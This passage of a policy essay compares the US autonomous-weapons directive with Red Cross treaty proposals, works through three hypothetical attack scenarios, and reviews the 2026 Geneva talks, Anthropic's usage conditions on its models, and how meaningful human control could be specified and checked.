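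Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires new approval. This rule could cover some of the software updates that make old test results unreliable, if officials agree on which changes are substantial.

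The directive also leaves much open. It doesn't forbid weapons that target people, and it doesn't cover mines. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The services have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since an army could achieve that by never attacking. The explanation is sensible, but without a number an outsider can't tell how many unintended attacks the Pentagon would accept.

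The directive is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had already revised its general targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine states that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

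In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that guidance with near-term deadlines for the command followed two months later. The Pentagon is clearly preparing for a war in which it might give up human approval of attacks, though these steps don't prove that it intends to.

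### What the Red Cross would forbid

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander who can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit must make sure that every attack it could carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any moment while it is active. A commander might manage this for a weapon that runs for ten minutes over open sea, but it would be practically impossible for one that runs for a whole day over a town.

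The organisation wants a treaty that bans two kinds of weapon. The first is weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which could include weapons that keep learning after activation. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly.

All other autonomous weapons would face limits on how long, over what area and on what scale they operate. They could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its earlier recommendations, suggests restricting targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A lorry or a bridge becomes a lawful target only through its use or intended use, and a sensor that recognises a lorry by its shape can't detect what the lorry is carrying.

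These limits are fairly close to current practice. The ICRC observes that armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons. It fears that armies are loosening these constraints.

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The words "in practice" could cover a drone designed to target cars but used over a road full of commuters. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial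 executions, proposed a moratorium until states had agreed on rules for such weapons. A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, would let states allow the weapons later, for instance if testing improved.

| | US directive, 2023 text | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | No ban on targeting people, but some defensive weapons that attack only objects skip senior review | Objects that are military by nature, never people |
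| Place and time | The limits its commander intends | Limits set by treaty, and only where civilians are absent |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | No use unless people can predict the effects |
| Power to stop an attack | Clear procedures for switching functions off, but no constant supervision | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary |
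| Explainability | Relevant personnel can explain the technology and data | Ban on systems that people can't sufficiently understand or explain |
| Records | Auditable methods and data, and monitoring once in service | Accountability left to other work |

Three imaginary attacks show how much these differences matter in practice.

### A ship under missile attack

Suppose a warship's radar picks up eight missiles 12 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 40 seconds. If an officer had to approve each shot, she would have five seconds per missile, and the ship's guns would need some of that time to fire. In practice, she decides whether to switch on the automatic mode and whether to stop it if it starts firing at the wrong target.

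The American directive and the Red Cross's proposal would both allow an autonomous weapon to defend a crewed ship against missiles on the open sea. The directive exempts such a weapon from senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only objects, and it defends the ship against urgent or massed attacks. The Red Cross would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to situations where civilians are not present. A missile meets the first condition, and the open sea usually meets the second.

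Delegation is riskier in a busy strait, because airliners and fishing boats may be close by, as they were when the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so speed alone would not reliably distinguish it from these missiles, but no airliner flies ten metres above the water. A weapon that fires only at objects that are both fast and very low is so much safer than one that fires at anything approaching without a friendly transponder signal. Operators of the Patriot batteries in Iraq could have held fire, but the software's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad. A narrow description of the target may protect more airliners than a supervisor with a few seconds to react, although the ship needs both.

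### A drone hunting vehicles in an emptied area

If an army orders civilians out of a valley and sends in drones to destroy any enemy vehicles they find, the rules begin to differ. Under the American directive, the drones are semi-autonomous and don't need senior review if an operator has picked out a particular formation of tanks for them to attack. Drones that look for any armoured vehicle count as autonomous and need that review. The Red Cross's limits would permit supervised attacks on tanks for a short time if the valley were truly empty of civilians, but would not permit attacks on ordinary lorries.

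An attack approved against a particular formation can widen during a single mission to include any armoured vehicle. Tan imagines a brigade launching a swarm against tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in any direction in those 20 minutes. The search area could therefore grow to about 314 square kilometres, and a tank found there may not belong to the original formation. The commander who approved the attack on that formation would then be responsible for a search across an area he had not examined.

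Civilians are protected mostly by the valley being empty, which the army only partly controls. Suppose the drones wrongly attack 5 percent of the civilian vehicles they see. If ten civilian vehicles are still in the valley and the drones see each one once, the army should expect 0.5 wrongful attacks. If five more drive in every hour, perhaps because farmers return for their animals, the expected number rises to 0.75 after one hour, when 15 vehicles have been in the valley, and to 2.5 after eight hours, when 50 have. A time limit therefore saves lives even though the detector's error rate stays the same.

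People who are old, ill or afraid of the road may stay behind after an order to leave, and they are still civilians in law. To satisfy either set of rules honestly, the commander would need recent pictures of the valley and a plan for checking it again, which is the kind of evidence that was missing at Minab. Even with perfect information about the vehicles, the drones might attack a tank whose crew had climbed out and raised their hands beside it. A supervisor with a live picture might prevent that, but a ban on targeting people directly wouldn't, because the software would still be aiming at the tank.

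### A system that selects people in a city

In the last case, a drone patrols a city and attacks people it classifies as fighters without human approval. The Red Cross would forbid this both because the weapon targets people and because it operates among civilians. Türk and Stop Killer Robots would forbid it too.

The American directive does not rule out such a weapon. The three officials would have to conclude that the system works despite realistic countermeasures, accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and leaves commanders an appropriate level of judgment. These conditions would be very hard to meet if the officials applied them strictly. Where fighters are a small share of the population, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The drone would also have to recognise from the air who is wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting. But a determined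 administration could approve the weapon or waive the review, and the directive gives nobody outside the Pentagon a say in either decision.

Supporters of a ban can argue that a rule for this case shouldn't depend on the judgment of three officials. Opponents can reply that software may one day recognise fighters better than soldiers do, and that a permanent ban would then lead to more civilian deaths. That reply would be stronger if trials in cities supported it. Until there is such evidence, a ban would prevent few attacks that could be justified, and states could amend a treaty if the evidence changed.

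Now suppose the same software scores the same people, but an officer has to approve each strike. The weapon is no longer autonomous, so the Red Cross's proposal, which excludes decision support, doesn't apply. The American directive covers the software only if it is part of a weapon system, and then it requires testing and human judgment but not the senior review. The city's residents would face almost the same risk if the officer spent only a few seconds on each name. This weak coverage of decision support is the largest gap in the current proposals. The strike on the school in Minab and the reported use of Lavender both involved decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

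### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. This requirement would have addressed part of the gap around decision support, but it might not have been enough on its own, since several people checked the target in Minab.

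The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the week. At the start, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked all its operative parts as disputed. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

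The final decision gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, of the advocacy group Lex International, says the United States and Russia chipped away at the text together. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled in bad faith while the United States looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine. In both accounts, neither country wanted binding rules. The United States had suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty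 in 15 months.

Opposition to a binding treaty went beyond these two. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a voluntary agreement, and some delegates thought existing law was sufficient. More than 100 states wanted new law, and China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported a new protocol or said they were ready to. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a government can vote for talks without committing itself to the result, and Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that support a binding instrument.

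Some campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties were stricter than the CCW's consensus rule would have allowed. A similar treaty could, within a few years, ban algorithms from selecting people as targets in cities, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries developing the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

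### When a company sets the condition

In early 2026, one of the strictest conditions came from a supplier, Anthropic. It let the US military use its Claude models for intelligence work, including within Maven, but refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. The company accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that the leading AI models of the time were too unreliable to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. This fits what is publicly known about testing, since nobody has published a trial in which a language model selected targets against an adapting enemy with an acceptably low error rate.

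The government also reasonably objected that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that an army can't plan a campaign around a product whose maker may withdraw it halfway through. But that objection applies mostly to switching off a system already in use. A supplier that says before signing that its product is unsafe for a certain purpose is doing what manufacturers ordinarily do, and the customer can buy from someone else.

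"Any lawful purpose" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can change or waive. In principle, following the directive should have led to the same result as Anthropic's refusal, because an unreliable weapon ought to fail the Pentagon's tests. The refusal made a practical difference only if the Pentagon might skip those tests or do them badly, which is plausible after the cuts to the office that oversees operational testing.

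The Pentagon responded by listing Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages the defence industry from working with a company, and the two sides went to court. The White House set out its own position in the June memorandum. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company may no longer unilaterally pull a deployed model from military use, even over safety concerns. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss another provision, which requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. These rules apply to every supplier, so a company that sets a condition like Anthropic's now risks losing its government contracts.

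### What if rivals don't comply?

The most common objection to binding limits is that only law-abiding armies would obey them. Russia has probably already used Ukrainian cities to test drones that choose their own targets, and a country that renounced such weapons might lose soldiers, territory or a war. The recent history of the landmine treaty, which the ICRC cites as a model, gives the objection some support. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

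Compliance would also be hard to verify. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said it waits for an operator's approval before attacking. An inspector who took the drone apart would find the same hardware whether or not it needed that approval. The limit is a software setting and a procedure, which an army could change overnight. Experts have disagreed for years about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked people autonomously in Libya, and the manufacturer disputes that they did.

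One reply is that the need to match a rival varies greatly between the three cases. A ship that waits for human approval may sink if the enemy's missiles are fast enough, and nobody at Geneva needed to forbid its defences. A drone that kills suspected fighters in a city rarely has to act within seconds, and an army gains little by being as willing as its rival to kill the wrong people. The argument from competition therefore supports autonomy in missile defence and perhaps in hunting tanks, but gives little support to autonomous killing of suspected fighters in cities, the use that worries campaigners most.

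Rivals can sometimes accept limits for their own reasons. A commander doesn't want weapons that attack his own troops or start a war by accident, whatever the other side does. The United States says that Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the APEC summit, although the American delegation declined to support a treaty. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had widely used them. That ban was easier to accept because no army yet depended on the weapon, but armies are quickly coming to depend on autonomous drones.

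### What if the link is jammed?

Human approval needs a working connection, and in Ukraine jamming often breaks it. Requiring a person to approve every attack may therefore let the enemy stop any attack by jamming, which is a serious disadvantage for an army that is being overrun.

However, a person can approve the target before the connection fails. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and complete the attack if they lost the signal. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but this shortens their range.

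Drones that lose contact before anyone has chosen a target are harder to justify. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that can't keep within its commander's limits must get new input or stop, so if jamming blocks new input, it must stop. The Red Cross's version adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. A sensible rule for the valley might let a drone without a link finish an attack on a tank that an operator had already selected, but not search for another. The army would lose some good attacks, but it would avoid having drones searching for targets when a convoy of refugees enters the valley and nobody can call them back.

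### Is "meaningful human control" too vague?

Campaigners and many governments want every attack to remain under meaningful human control. Roughly, this means that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be really theirs. Hardly anyone opposes this, partly because each government can decide for itself how much is enough. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour might count as being in control, and so might one who drew a boundary on a map the day before. Tan considers the American phrase about appropriate judgment equally ambiguous, so replacing one phrase with the other would resolve little.

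A vague standard can still be law. Courts and officers already apply words such as "feasible" and "excessive" and work out their meaning case by case. The meaning of "human control" may never develop this way, because few cases reach a court and armies keep most of the evidence secret.

Drafters could instead write conditions that an inspector can check. One proposal for US law would set a minimum decision time of five seconds. This is clear, but it is a quarter of the time that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. At five seconds each, one person could approve 720 targets an hour, or the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran in 83 minutes. An army could obey the rule and still have no real control. Yet five seconds might be too long for the ship's defences.

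The time a person needs depends on what they have to find out, so a better rule would start by specifying that. For an attack on a building, it could require a picture more recent than a certain date, the source of the label, and the name of an officer who compared the two. For the drones in the valley, it could require a map of the permitted area, a time when they must stop attacking, and a dated check that civilians have left. In both cases, the army could record the software version, any warnings, and who dismissed them. An inspector could verify each item without deciding what "meaningful" means, and an officer could cite a missing item as a reason to refuse.

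Even rules like these wouldn't guarantee careful decisions, because a bored officer can tick a box beside a new picture as easily as beside an old one. But a false entry would leave evidence against the person who made it, and investigators could use the records to find out whether the officer had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent the attack.
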